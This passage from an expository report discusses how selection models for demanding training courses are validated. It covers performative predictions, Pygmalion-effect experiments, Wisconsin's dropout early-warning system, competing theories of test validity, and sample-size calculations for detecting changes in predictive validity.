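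The mistake also hid the recruits' weakness from the people in charge of them, who saw respectable scores in their files and so had no low score to react to. The men of Project 100,000, by contrast, entered under a programme defined by their low scores. But the misnormed recruits don't represent every rejected applicant, because the lowest scorers failed to qualify even with inflated scores.

The evidence on pilots is weaker. Trent and Aguilar cite the 63.2 percent attrition among trainees who scored below 10 as a reason to keep the cutoff at 10. Each score band in their data included at least 270 people, so chance alone is unlikely to have moved that figure by more than about six percentage points. But more than a third of these trainees finished the course, which amounts to at least 99 people whom a strict cutoff would have excluded.

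Both figures are hard to apply to the applicants who didn't get in. Everyone in the main validation had either met the minimum scores or received a waiver, and waivers are not given at random. An officer who recommends one for a candidate with a score of 7 presumably has a reason, such as outstanding leadership or good reports from a flying instructor. If those reasons predict success, the rejected candidates would have failed even more often than 63.2 percent of the time, and the case for the cut is stronger than it looks. But if waivers went to people with useful connections, or to whoever was available to fill empty seats in a class, the rejected candidates might be much like those who received waivers.

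Suppose 1,000 people score below the cut, 100 of them get waivers, and 37 of those 100 pass. Without any assumption about the other 900, the pass rate for all 1,000 could be anything from 3.7 to 93.7 percent. If the Air Force assumes that people with waivers are at least as likely to pass as people without them, the top of that range falls to 37 percent. That might be enough to justify the cut without assuming that the two groups are the same.

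The Air Force could test the assumption by recording why it granted each waiver. Trainees who got in because a class had empty seats, or because they applied before the minimum existed, would be a better guide to rejected applicants than trainees someone had recommended.

### Admitting people in order to learn

A course can also admit a few people partly to learn how they perform. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman apply this idea to hiring, where an employer must balance choosing people from groups with a proven record against choosing people from groups it knows little about. An ordinary model ranks applicants by predicted success and gives no weight to what the employer could learn by choosing them.

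Their algorithm ranks applicants by predicted success plus a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose the invented course has trained 400 people with science degrees, of whom 60 percent graduated, and 10 people with music degrees, of whom 50 percent did. A ranking based only on past results puts applicants with science degrees first. If the bonus is one standard error, their figure rises only to 62 percent, because it is based on 400 results. The figure for applicants with music degrees rises to 66 percent, because it is based on just 10 results, so they rank first.

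The bonus shrinks as results come in. If the course has trained 100 musicians and 50 have graduated, their graduation rate plus the bonus is 55 percent, and the scientists rank first again. If 65 have graduated, the total is 70 percent, and the old ranking was wrong. With an ordinary model, the course might never have discovered this, because it would have stopped admitting musicians after the first ten.

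Li, Raymond and Bergman tested their approach on applications for professional jobs at a large American company. The algorithm selected applicants to interview, and a selection counted as a success if the applicant was hired. The applicants it selected were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters chose, and they were also a more diverse group. A conventional model improved the hiring rate too, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had.

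The researchers worked from past records, so they had their own problem of selective labels, because nobody knew whether an applicant whom the recruiters had passed over would have got the job. They dealt with this partly by reweighting the records and partly by comparing lenient recruiters with strict ones. Being hired is also the company's own judgement of an applicant, and it doesn't show who later did the job well.

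Exploration is slower and riskier on a hard course than at the interview stage. An interview takes an hour, and the company soon knows the result. A trainee pilot occupies a place for about a year, and somebody who isn't ready may get hurt, so the staff would want to explore only among applicants close to the cutoff and keep any medical or safety minimum. They would also have to be cautious about old results. If musicians hear that the course is taking musicians, next year's applicants may differ from the ten in the records, so the uncertainty measured by the bonus should grow again.

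Admitting a small number of rejected applicants might still be practical. The invented course could keep 10 of its 200 places each year for people just below the cut. If 30 percent of them graduated, compared with 50 percent of the people they replaced, the course would have two fewer graduates a year. After five years it would have 50 results, enough to estimate their graduation rate to within about 13 percentage points. That estimate would be rough, but the course currently has no results for people the model rejected.

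## Does a prediction change how trainees are treated, and whether they pass?

A selection score can still affect trainees after they are admitted, because it often stays in their files, where instructors can read it and use it to decide whom to help.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 trainees a 70 percent risk of failing, and 70 of them would fail if nobody reacted to the forecast. If the staff give everyone in the group a mentor and mentoring halves the risk, 35 fail. If the instructors instead decide that the group is a waste of their time, 90 fail.

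| How the staff respond | Trainees who fail | Expected squared error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore the forecast | 70 | 0.21 |
| They mentor the group | 35 | 0.35 |
| They neglect the group | 90 | 0.13 |

The model appears least accurate on the course where its predictions helped trainees most. An analyst who didn't know about the mentors might scrap it, because 65 of the 100 people it predicted would struggle did fine. On the course that neglected the group, the same analyst would probably conclude that the model was right, or even a little too optimistic.

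When a prediction affects whether trainees pass but not their features, the effect is called outcome performativity. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes it with a function p\*(x, ŷ), the probability of an outcome for a person with features x who receives the prediction ŷ.

In the example, the trainees and the forecast are the same in every row of the table, and only the staff's response differs. So p\* depends on how the staff of a particular course respond to the forecast, as well as on the trainees. Evidence that a score helped trainees at one school may not apply to another school that buys the same software.

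Staff would choose neglect to minimize squared error but mentoring to maximize the number of graduates. The earlier coaching example had the same conflict, but there the staff changed the forecast. Here the forecast stays the same, and their choice between neglect and mentoring makes the result better or worse.

### How a harmful model stays accurate

A policy that looks sensible can do the same harm to a neglected group as unusually callous instructors would. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a hypothetical case from medicine. A hospital wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst forecasts, so the hospital stops treating them, even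 though fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy. These patients now die sooner, and the model becomes better at distinguishing patients who live longer from those who die sooner.

The same thing could happen on the invented course, where 65 of the 100 higher scorers and 35 of the 100 lower scorers graduate. Suppose everyone has been getting coaching, and the staff withdraw it from the lower half to save money. If 20 of the lower half now graduate instead of 35, the course has 85 graduates instead of 100. The validity coefficient rises from .30 to .46, and the area under the curve, the measure Coombs used for the Ranger model, rises from .65 to .73 (counting ties as half).

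Suppose nobody is being coached, and then the staff start coaching the lower half. If 50 of them graduate instead of 35, the course has 115 graduates, but the validity coefficient falls to .15 and the area under the curve to .58. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a case like this "beneficial self-defeating", and warn that an organisation might withdraw a helpful policy because these measures fell.

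They prove when a change in the area under the curve indicates harm and when it indicates benefit. Applied to coaching, their results are:

| Who got coaching before | Who gets it now | If the area under the curve rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Those likely to pass | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Those likely to pass | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Those likely to fail | Benefit | Harm |
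| Nobody | Those likely to fail | Harm | Benefit |

A rise in the model's accuracy means that the pass rates of trainees predicted to pass and those predicted to fail have moved further apart. Whether that is good depends on which group's treatment changed, so an analyst also needs to know who was getting help before the model was introduced. Few courses record this.

The proof covers a deliberately simple setting in which the model has one yes-or-no feature, the old policy treated everybody or nobody, and the mix of people stays the same. When van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated this setting with a range of ordinary treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the area under the curve by more than 0.1.

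Checking calibration is more informative. In the coaching example, the model gave the lower half a 35 percent chance of graduating, but only 20 percent did, and a calibration check would reveal that gap. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and still calibrated once it is guiding decisions, those decisions had no effect on outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or the changes made no difference. If a course uses a model to decide whom to help, continued calibration is therefore a sign that using the model isn't helping more trainees pass.

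### Labels assigned by lottery

These examples assume that instructors respond to predictions. The best-known military test of that assumption is a 1982 experiment by the psychologists Dov Eden and Abraham Shani on 105 soldiers in an Israeli combat command course. According to "Truth 28. You Get What You Expect" in *The Truth About Managing People*, the course's four instructors heard that a third of the trainees had high potential, a third had normal potential, and the rest had unknown potential. The researchers had assigned these labels at random.

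The trainees with the high label did significantly better on objective achievement tests. They also had more positive attitudes and thought more highly of their leaders. With about 35 people in each group, a difference usually has to be about half a standard deviation to reach statistical significance, so the measured effect on test results must have been at least roughly that large.

The instructors had ample opportunity to treat some trainees differently from others. The course lasted 15 weeks, according to HRM Online's *Your expectations of employees can determine their performance at work*, and instructors and trainees spent 16 hours a day together, according to Call Centre Helper's *Are You a Management Chicken or Egg*. Few university lecturers or employers spend that much time with their students or staff.

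Psychologists call this the Pygmalion effect. Hezkiau-Ludwig and Eden (2010), in *Bottom-Up Pygmalion*, explain it as a chain: a leader who expects more of people leads them better, they come to believe in themselves, and they try harder and perform better. Eden told HRM Online that leaders smile and nod more at people they expect to do well, and stand closer to them. Small signs of approval may matter on a hard course. In *Prediction model for attrition from a combat unit training program*, Israeli recruits who felt that their commander didn't appreciate them were more likely to drop out. (That is only a correlation, and commanders may simply appreciate good soldiers more.)

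Later experiments gave similar results on average. Across 13 results from work organisations, the mean effect was 0.81 standard deviations, and it was larger in military settings and among people who had started out performing badly. If scores follow a bell curve and half the trainees would normally pass a course, an effect of 0.81 would raise the pass rate from 50 to 79 percent.

Labelling trainees might not produce that many more graduates. In Eden and Shani's experiment, the same instructors taught trainees with different labels, and they may have given the favoured third more of their time by giving everyone else less. If so, the gap between the groups overstates the gain for the course as a whole.

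Another Israeli experiment avoided this problem by comparing whole squads, and dealt directly with low test scores. The researchers randomly chose 17 of 34 squad leaders and led them to believe that a low score on a fitness test didn't mean a soldier was incapable. The other 17 heard nothing about how to interpret the scores. Low scorers in the first set of squads improved more, kept their advantage at a later test, and were more satisfied, without becoming significantly more anxious. Men with higher scores also benefited, so the leaders don't seem to have taken help away from them.

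This matters for selection because instructors on a hard course routinely see fitness results. A low score may be a good reason to expect trouble and also cause some of it. The misnormed recruits of the late 1970s avoided this effect because a norming error had inflated their scores.

### When the effect fails to appear

Raising a leader's expectations doesn't always improve trainees' performance. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecy and Gender* (1995), Dvir, Eden and Banjo told women in charge of female officer cadets that randomly chosen cadets had unusual potential. The leaders believed it and expected more of those cadets, but no measure of performance improved. Most earlier studies that confirmed the effect in adults had been of men. The British Psychological Society's *Your boss's expectations shape your performance* describes a possible explanation, that soldiers may take a female leader less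 seriously in a masculine setting, and a leader's confidence helps only people who trust the leader. That explanation is less convincing here because the cadets were also women.

Hezkiau-Ludwig and Eden tested the effect in the other direction, from tutors to their supervisors, using something very like an invented selection model. They emailed student tutors to say that a profile with 95 percent accuracy had identified their supervisor as excellent. The tutors expected more of these supervisors (4.48 versus 4.12 on a five-point scale), but the supervisors performed no better. The study had only 54 supervisors, and fewer for some measures, so it could have missed a modest effect.

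The Pygmalion effect has also been hard to turn into a training method. *Implanting pygmalion leadership style through workshop training* reports seven field experiments by Eden, Geller and colleagues on workshops that taught managers to convey high expectations. *Being Honest About the Pygmalion Effect* (2015) quotes Eden complaining that the effect "hasn't made the difference it should have in the world". The article argues that high expectations have helped only when they affected teachers' behaviour unconsciously. If so, an order to expect more of everyone might achieve little.

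The most serious doubts come from schools, where the research began. In a review of work on teachers' expectations, the psychologists Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that self-fulfilling effects are real but usually small, and that expectations often match results because teachers judge their pupils accurately. A teacher who has marked a pupil's homework for two months has good evidence about how the pupil will do in the exam. A strong correlation between the teacher's forecast and the exam result is therefore weak evidence that the forecast had any influence.

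Even small effects can matter. If instructors' expectations affected results with a correlation of only .10, and half of a group of 200 trainees would otherwise pass, then 55 of the 100 trainees the instructors favoured would pass, compared with 45 of the other 100. Ten people would have a different result because of those expectations, though the total number of graduates wouldn't change.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different situations. In the experiments, instructors got a label from an apparently reliable source before they knew the trainees, whereas teachers in ordinary schools form their own views and can revise them. A selection score is like the experimental label on the first day of a course, when instructors know little else about the trainees. After a month of watching them run, navigate and fly, instructors probably rely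 on the score much less.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly ten years of the state's data.

The system scored pupils in grades 5 to 8 (about ages 10 to 14) using more than 40 features, such as test results, family income and school size, and labelled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. School staff could look up the results on a website, and around two-thirds of districts did so regularly. High school counsellors mainly used them to decide which new pupils to look at first.

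The labels were fairly accurate. About 97 percent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those at moderate risk and just under 70 percent of those at high risk. The area under the curve was .80. But the scores were too pessimistic throughout, and more so for White pupils. White pupils with a score of around .35 graduated about 80 percent of the time, as did non-White pupils with a score of around .60. A counsellor who worked strictly from the lowest score up would have reached these White pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

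Help can't be the main reason the scores are pessimistic in this case. Successful help would make scores pessimistic, as in the mentoring example, but the gap for those White pupils is about 45 percentage points, far more than the label could plausibly cause.

Perdomo and colleagues estimated that effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The state labelled a pupil high risk if the score plus a margin of error, usually .03, was below .785, which in practice put the cut-off at a score of about .755. Pupils at .754 and .756 are nearly identical, but only the pupil at .754 gets the high-risk label. If more pupils graduate just below the cut-off than just above it, the label is probably the reason.

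| Change in label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95 percent confidence interval | Pupils near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

The high-risk label may therefore have been a self-negating prophecy, as the state intended, or it may have had no effect. An effect of five percentage points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The state labels about 7,000 pupils in each grade as high risk, so if the estimate held for all of them, the label would add around 340 graduates a year. But the interval runs from roughly 140 fewer graduates to 830 more.

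The study had data on over 200,000 pupils, but too few were near the line to reliably detect an effect of that size. It would have needed nearly four times as many. The result also applies only to pupils close to the line, and it compares one label with another. Counsellors could see scores for pupils on both sides, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if Wisconsin had never built the system.

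Two earlier trials tested warning systems as a whole by randomly giving them to some schools and not others. In one, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, slightly fewer pupils were chronically absent after a year in schools with the system, but suspensions and low grades were no different. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial followed pupils long enough to show much about graduation.

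One likely reason for the weak results is that a score doesn't help anybody by itself. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what they did. Some schools may have arranged tutoring while others just read the list. The label could also have discouraged pupils. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former pupil said, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them". If the label helped some pupils and hurt others, the average result wouldn't show either effect.

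Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. They built a model that used only data about schools and districts. Of the 11 percent of pupils it ranked as most at risk, 68 percent graduated, compared with 61 percent of those picked by a model that also used data about individual pupils. If an intervention raises a pupil's chance of graduating by five points, it adds 50 graduates per 1,000 pupils in either group. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions about whole schools would also be easier to act on. But a struggling pupil at a good school gets overlooked. A single demanding course has no districts to compare, but there too, a better ranking adds little if the help that follows works about equally well for everyone near the bottom.

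### Separating the score from the trainee

With ordinary records, it is usually hard to separate the effect of a prediction from the effects of the features it is based on, because people with the same features get the same prediction. If unfit trainees get low scores and then fail, the cause could be their fitness, the way instructors treated them because of their scores, or both. Wisconsin's cut-off gave the researchers a way around this problem.

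Suppose fitness runs from 0 to 1, a model predicts a pass rate of 0.2 + 0.6 × fitness, and the records match this exactly. Perhaps instructors ignore the predictions and fitness does all the work. But the records would look just the same if the true formula were

pass rate = 0.1 + 0.3 × fitness + 0.5 × prediction

Putting the model's prediction into this formula gives 0.2 + 0.6 × fitness again, so no amount of data from the course could distinguish the two explanations.

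The two formulas give different pass rates when the staff change the model. Suppose the new model gives everyone a 50 percent chance. If predictions have no effect, 20 percent of the least fit trainees and 80 percent of the fittest will pass. If the other formula is true, 35 percent and 65 percent will pass. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that an analyst who ignores this kind of effect makes errors that grow with the strength of the effect and the distance between the old and new predictions.

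They give three conditions under which the remedy mentioned earlier, treating the prediction as another predictor, can work:

- The predictions contain some randomness. Two equally fit trainees then get different predictions, and any average difference in their results comes from the predictions. An organisation may already add randomness for another reason, such as privacy.
- The model is more complicated than the real link between features and outcomes. Suppose success rises smoothly with running speed, but a quirk in the model gives unusually high scores to people who run a mile in 6:10 to 6:15. If those runners pass more often than people slightly faster and slightly slower, the scores are probably responsible.
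- The model gives only a few distinct outputs, such as risk labels. Fitness has no sudden jump at the boundary between two labels, so a sudden jump in results there points to the label. The Wisconsin study used the same idea.

The condition about complicated models is the riskiest to rely on, because it assumes that real outcomes vary more smoothly than the model's predictions. For example, a run time of 6:15 might really matter if the course had a test with that limit. Relying on random assignment is safer. Kim and Perdomo show that with enough data in which predictions or decisions were assigned at random, an analyst can learn one model of how people respond, and then use it to find a good policy for many aims, from accurate forecasts to more graduates.

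All of these methods need the model's predictions, which many organisations don't keep. Once an organisation replaces a model, it may be impossible to reconstruct what instructors saw. Perdomo and colleagues had Wisconsin's scores, so they also checked whether the scores improved a forecast that already used every other feature. The results again left open the possibility that the scores had no effect.

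The basic method also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. On a real course it often will, because an instructor who spends an evening with one trainee isn't spending it with another. The squad experiment also broke this assumption, but there the benefits spread to the higher scorers.

### Forecasts that change during the course

Some military researchers now update their forecasts during training. Dijksma, Hof and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of a Dynamically Updated Prediction Model for Attrition*, used records from 744 Dutch marine recruits. Their model estimates each remaining recruit's chance of dropping out at set points in the course. Its 21 predictors include mental and physical health as these change during training.

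A forecast made before training uses features that instructors can no longer affect. For example, Huijzer, de Jonge and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting special forces dropout via explainable machine learning*, tested 274 special forces recruits, of whom 196 dropped out. Physical and psychological tests predicted dropout with an area under the curve of .70. When forecasts are repeated, however, an instructor's reaction in one week can change a recruit's confidence or injuries, which become predictors the next week. Predictions then affect the features as well as the outcome, which goes beyond outcome performativity.

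These forecasts are usually meant to prompt a response. In Belgium, more than 40 percent of recruits leave the army early, and *Continuous Monitoring of Recruits During Military Basic Training to Mitigate Attrition* calls detecting those at risk "of the utmost importance". Researchers who tracked US reconnaissance Marines found that psychological factors could predict withdrawals one or two days ahead. One of them, Leslie Saxon, was already testing whether coaching would persuade more trainees to stay, according to the University of Southern California.

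If such help works, it will change the records used to train the next model. Suppose 100 recruits have knee pain in week five, and 40 of them will leave that week without help. The staff rest every recruit whose predicted risk is above 30 percent, and only 15 of the 100 leave. A model retrained on these results will predict a 15 percent risk for recruits with knee pain. Because that is below the 30 percent cutoff, the next year's staff rest no one with sore knees, and 40 leave again.

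Recording who rested would help the analyst avoid this mistake, but only if some recruits with knee pain kept training. If they all rested, the new records can't show the risk of training without rest, which is what the staff need to know.

The help would also affect forecasts for later weeks. Rest keeps 25 recruits on the course who would otherwise have left, and they start week six with sore knees. If five of them leave that week, attrition in week six goes up, even though the training is no harder than before.

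## How should a selection model be validated once it is in use?

A course changes its own attrition records when it rests injured recruits, attracts fitter applicants or coaches its weakest trainees. The staff therefore can't judge from a new validity coefficient whether their model still works until they decide what "works" means.

### Validity belongs to a use

The usual American reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations publish together. APA's *Validity*, a chapter of the 2014 edition, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Speaking of "the validity of the test" is therefore a mistake, because the same scores may support one claim and not another.

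The chapter gives the example of a school district that tests children before kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. If high scorers do better at kindergarten tasks, the scores are a valid guide to readiness. But the district would need different evidence to claim that its policy does children the most good, because low scorers might gain the most from going.

Staff who use a selection model usually rely on several claims at once:

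- Among current applicants, those with higher scores are more likely to graduate.
- This will still be true after applicants learn how the score works.
- The rejected applicants would have graduated less often than the people admitted.
- The course produces more graduates, or trains them more cheaply, than it would without the model.

The coefficient of .39 for the US Air Force's pilot score is evidence for the claim about current applicants but is barely relevant to the other claims. However, according to the APA chapter, analysts should report factors that could undermine those claims, including self-selection, attrition, test takers' motivation and preparation, and any changes since the study. The US military takes the same view of validity for its enlistment test. DTAC's *Validity Evidence Supporting the Uses of ASVAB Scores* (2026) lists the consequences of using scores among five sources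 of validity evidence.

### Do consequences count?

Psychologists disagree about whether the effects of using a test are part of its validity. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that they are, because judging how well a test works requires looking at what happens when people use it. But he counted a bad effect against validity only if it came from a fault in the measurement, either because the test leaves out part of what it should measure or because its scores depend on something irrelevant. One of his examples is a reading test whose passage some people already know, which makes their scores too high. Coaching in test-taking tricks can also make scores too high.

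By contrast, James Popham argued in 1997 that testers were right to worry about the consequences of testing but wrong to treat them as part of validity. *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (Cizek, 2015) develops this position by separating the question of what scores mean from the question of whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. Strong evidence on one question can't make up for weak evidence on the other. A biology exam may cover the syllabus well without being a good diploma requirement, and requiring it may keep more pupils in school even if it measures biology poorly. Cizek quotes William Mehrens's comparison with a blood test for prostate cancer, whose accuracy doesn't depend on the results of any treatment that follows.

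Cizek would study the consequences of using a test separately from the meaning of its scores, with methods of programme evaluation such as cost-benefit analysis. That separation depends on his claim that the meaning of a score is "typically unaffected" by what people do with it, which isn't true of a model that changes its applicants. Once cadets get 50 free flying hours, having 50 hours no longer indicates that someone cared enough to pay for them. Cizek allows for exceptions but calls them rare. In his example, an experiment on packing golf balls, men did worse because the assembly line was too close for people with long arms. Their higher failure rate showed that the test was partly measuring arm length.

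The two positions agree more in practice than the dispute suggests. Suppose a course announces that run times count heavily. If applicants learn pacing tricks that are no use in training, both sides would say that the score has become less valid. If slow runners who would have failed do not apply, neither side would call the score less valid, though both would want the staff to know. The positions differ over what "valid" means when a report applies it to the model. For Messick, the word covers the effects of using the model. Cizek would expect a separate report on whether to use it, and the two reports could reach opposite verdicts.

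Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the broad meaning of validity, arguing that courts and officials already rely on it. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that chose people for better jobs with intelligence tests it had never linked to job performance. In 1972 a federal court in California stopped schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in special classes. The court accepted that the classes harmed children because they gave them no way to advance. In a case like that, a correlation between low scores and poor later results would have proved little, since the placement could have produced the correlation by causing the poor results.

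Shepard's argument is persuasive for selection models, because a commander who hears that a model is valid will probably assume that using it is a good idea. Welner points out that when Mehrens warned against mixing the two questions, the tests under discussion were mainly meant to measure pupils' learning. A selection model exists to make decisions. Critics usually complain that the broad definition gives analysts too much to study, but Shepard answers that analysts can list the claims behind a use and investigate the most doubtful ones first.

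### Recording scores before using them

*Consequences Validity Evidence*, a paper on training health professionals, describes an assessment as a kind of intervention. That suggests testing a selection model the way doctors test a treatment, starting with measurements taken before anyone uses the model.

Staff can validate a new test by giving it to everyone, selecting people in the old way without using the new scores, and later comparing those scores with the results. The U.S. Army Research Institute did something similar with questionnaires on temperament and job interests, which 8,103 soldiers completed just after joining. By the end of training, it had routine records for 7,599 of them but more detailed measures of performance for only 1,194. The results were good enough for the Army to start giving one of the tests, the personality test TAPAS, to applicants.

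Because the scores aren't used in selection or training, this design shows how well they predict when no instructor has reacted to them and no applicant has prepared for them. It can't show what happens once the scores affect decisions. The soldiers had already enlisted, so they had little reason to exaggerate, and Loy and colleagues found that personality tests predict much less well when people have something to gain. The Army partly addressed this problem with what the U.S. Army Research Institute calls an initial operational test, in which applicants took TAPAS while researchers kept collecting outcomes. Ployhart (2021), in *Air Force Personnel Center Best Practices Guide*, also treats the move from experimental to operational use as a separate topic, with sections on checking the model on new people and on retesting.

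Keeping scores hidden also helps once the model is in use. If staff select trainees by score but don't tell the instructors the scores, the instructors can't treat trainees differently because of them.

### Drawing the last places by lot

A course can fill a few of its places by lot from applicants near the cut. If the invented course admits its 170 highest scorers and draws the last 30 by lot from the next 60 applicants, about 15 of the winners each year would otherwise have missed the cut, or about 75 over five years.

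A lottery admits people at random, so a board can't pick the most promising low scorers, as it might when granting waivers. But the lottery can't show how many people far below the cut would graduate. It also can't show how the model has changed its applicants, because everyone in the draw decided to apply and prepared under the same rule.

The draw may not even show whether the ranking works near the cut. Suppose 42 percent of the upper 30 applicants in the draw would graduate and 36 percent of the lower 30. The staff would need about 1,000 results from each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Collecting them would take nearly 70 years at 15 a year from each half.

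### Comparing people on either side of the cut

The Wisconsin evaluation compared pupils just above and just below a cut-off to estimate the effect of a risk label. A course can do the same if a score determines who gets something after admission, such as remedial lessons. The method is less useful for admission itself, because people below the cut-off never take the course and so can't graduate or fail. The staff could compare only outcomes that can be measured for both groups, such as earnings five years later. That would estimate how admission affects people near the cut-off, but it wouldn't show how well the score predicts.

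The method also depends on people just above and just below the cut being alike, and publishing the cut score can make them differ. Suppose 40 applicants used to score one point below the cut and 40 one point above. After publication, those who just miss it retake the test, and the numbers change to 15 and 65. The group just above the cut now includes people who had the time and determination to try again. This pile-up is useful evidence that applicants are responding to the rule, but staff can no longer treat the two groups as equivalent.

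### Starting at some sites first

An organisation with many recruiting districts or schools can introduce the model at half of them, chosen at random, and at the rest a year or two later. This is the most direct test of whether using the model produces more graduates. The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changes at the early sites, including who applies, how they prepare and how instructors treat them, but it can't show how much each change contributes.

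The number of sites limits a trial's precision more than the number of trainees does. If graduation rates normally vary between sites with a standard deviation of 8 points, a trial with 10 sites in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, however many trainees each site has. The Rangers couldn't run such a trial because they have only one selection course.

Applicants in districts without the model can also read the same coaching websites as applicants in districts with it, which makes the two groups of sites more alike and shrinks the estimated effect. If applicants take years to respond, a one-year head start may show little beyond the instructors' first reactions.

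### Comparing weights before and after publication

A single course can fit the same model separately to intakes from before and after it published its selection rule. If the weight on a questionnaire falls by half while the weight on a measure that applicants can't easily change stays the same, gaming is a likely explanation. If run times improve and a given time still goes with the same chance of graduating, applicants have probably become fitter.

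This design is the easiest to run because it needs only good records, but it gives the weakest evidence about causes because it has no comparison group. New instructors or a harder field exercise can also change the weights. The staff need to know exactly when the rule became public, which version of the score each applicant received and what the instructors saw. Krueger and colleagues recommended that Air Force Special Warfare assign responsibility for its selection data, use consistent names and build in checks, which suggests that even an organisation that tests people this intensively can't assume its records are reliable.

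### Predicting what would happen without help

If the model predicts that a trainee will fail and instructors then help that trainee pass, the prediction will look wrong. One answer is to predict how trainees would do without that help.

In *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) make the case for this using measures of fairness. An organisation might require a model's predictions to be equally reliable for men and women. In their simulated example, a model predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds by 10, which raises a low-income applicant's chance from 30 to 81 percent. Suppose women are the poorer group and the model starts out equally reliable for both sexes. Lenders then approve more loans for women predicted not to buy a home. Many of these women do buy one, so the model's negative predictions become less reliable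 for women than for men. The model appears less fair and less accurate as the lenders do more to help these women.

None of this happens if the model predicts whether each person would buy a home without a loan. Giving someone a loan can't change whether they would have bought a home without it, so a model that is equally reliable for both groups at the start remains so. Similarly, a forecast that 70 of 100 trainees would fail a course without mentoring is still correct if mentoring reduces the number who fail to 35.

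It is hard to check a prediction of how a mentored trainee would have done without help. The analyst needs results for similar trainees who had no mentor. The two groups are comparable only if the staff assigned mentors at random or the records contain everything that influenced both the mentoring and the results. The staff also have to define "no help", because every trainee on the course gets some teaching.

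Mishler and Dalmasso's suggestion that this approach bypasses performativity and avoids the need for retraining is too hopeful for a selection model. Their proof assumes that the same kinds of people turn up before and after the model comes into use, with the same chances of success at each level of help. It therefore covers changes in how staff treat trainees, but not slow runners who stay away or applicants who learn tricks. Such a forecast also doesn't show whom to help, because the trainee most likely to fail may not be the one who would benefit most from a mentor.

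### How many people it takes

Suppose an air force wants to know whether publishing its formula has reduced the validity coefficient from .39 to .30. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of that size and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The standard method first converts each correlation r to

z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which gives 0.412 for .39 and 0.310 for .30. The number of people needed in each intake is then

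n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84)/(z₁ − z₂))² + 3

or about 1,500 before publication and 1,500 after. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. (The formula is only approximate when the outcome is pass or fail.)

The invented course, with 200 entrants a year, would need seven and a half years of records on each side of the comparison. Comparing one year with another would give about a one in six chance of detecting the fall. An unchanged coefficient would also be weak evidence of stability, because with 200 people in each intake the margin of error on the change is about ±.17.

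Large armed forces can collect enough data. The U.S. Army Research Institute has followed about 11,000 soldiers from the end of training through two later points in their careers. But over several years, both the course and the office that keeps the records may change. The US Air Force used its pilot score throughout the 2000s, but according to Ployhart, it eliminated its personnel research division in 1999 and had no organisation for research on selection until it funded a new branch in 2010.

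Comparing regression slopes instead of correlations can reduce the number of people needed to detect a change. According to the APA chapter, "regression equations are more useful than correlation coefficients" for linking particular scores to particular levels of performance. Suppose the correlation falls from .39 to .30 because tricks add random variation to the scores. The spread of scores then grows by a factor of 1.3, and the slope, meaning the extra success that goes with each extra point, falls by about 41 percent, while the correlation falls by only 23 percent. Detecting the change in slope takes about 430 people in each intake, instead of the 1,500 needed to detect the change in correlation. This advantage disappears if the correlation fell for a reason that left the spread of scores unchanged, such as a less consistent course.

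Counting graduates can also reveal a large problem early. If the old model predicts that 100 of this year's 200 entrants will graduate and only 80 do, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The applicants or the course has probably changed, but the count doesn't show which.

### Secret rules and smaller weights

Staff can also design the model so that there is less to detect. They can keep its rules secret, but rules tend to leak, and people who don't know them guess. Leaks probably reach applicants with a friend in the unit first. They also make validation harder, because a leak has no official date and staff can't tell which intakes knew the rules.

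A reasonable compromise is to publish what the course demands and how to train for it, while keeping the exact weights and the questionnaire's scoring private. The APA chapter says that materials for test takers should give practical guidance on the value of preparation, including coaching. Staff could test the effect of disclosure by sending a detailed training guide to a random half of the people who enquire. If those who receive it score higher and graduate more often, the guide has helped them improve. If they score higher but people with a given score graduate less often than before, some of the increase in scores probably comes from gaming. Recipients will share the guide with friends, so the comparison will understate its effect.

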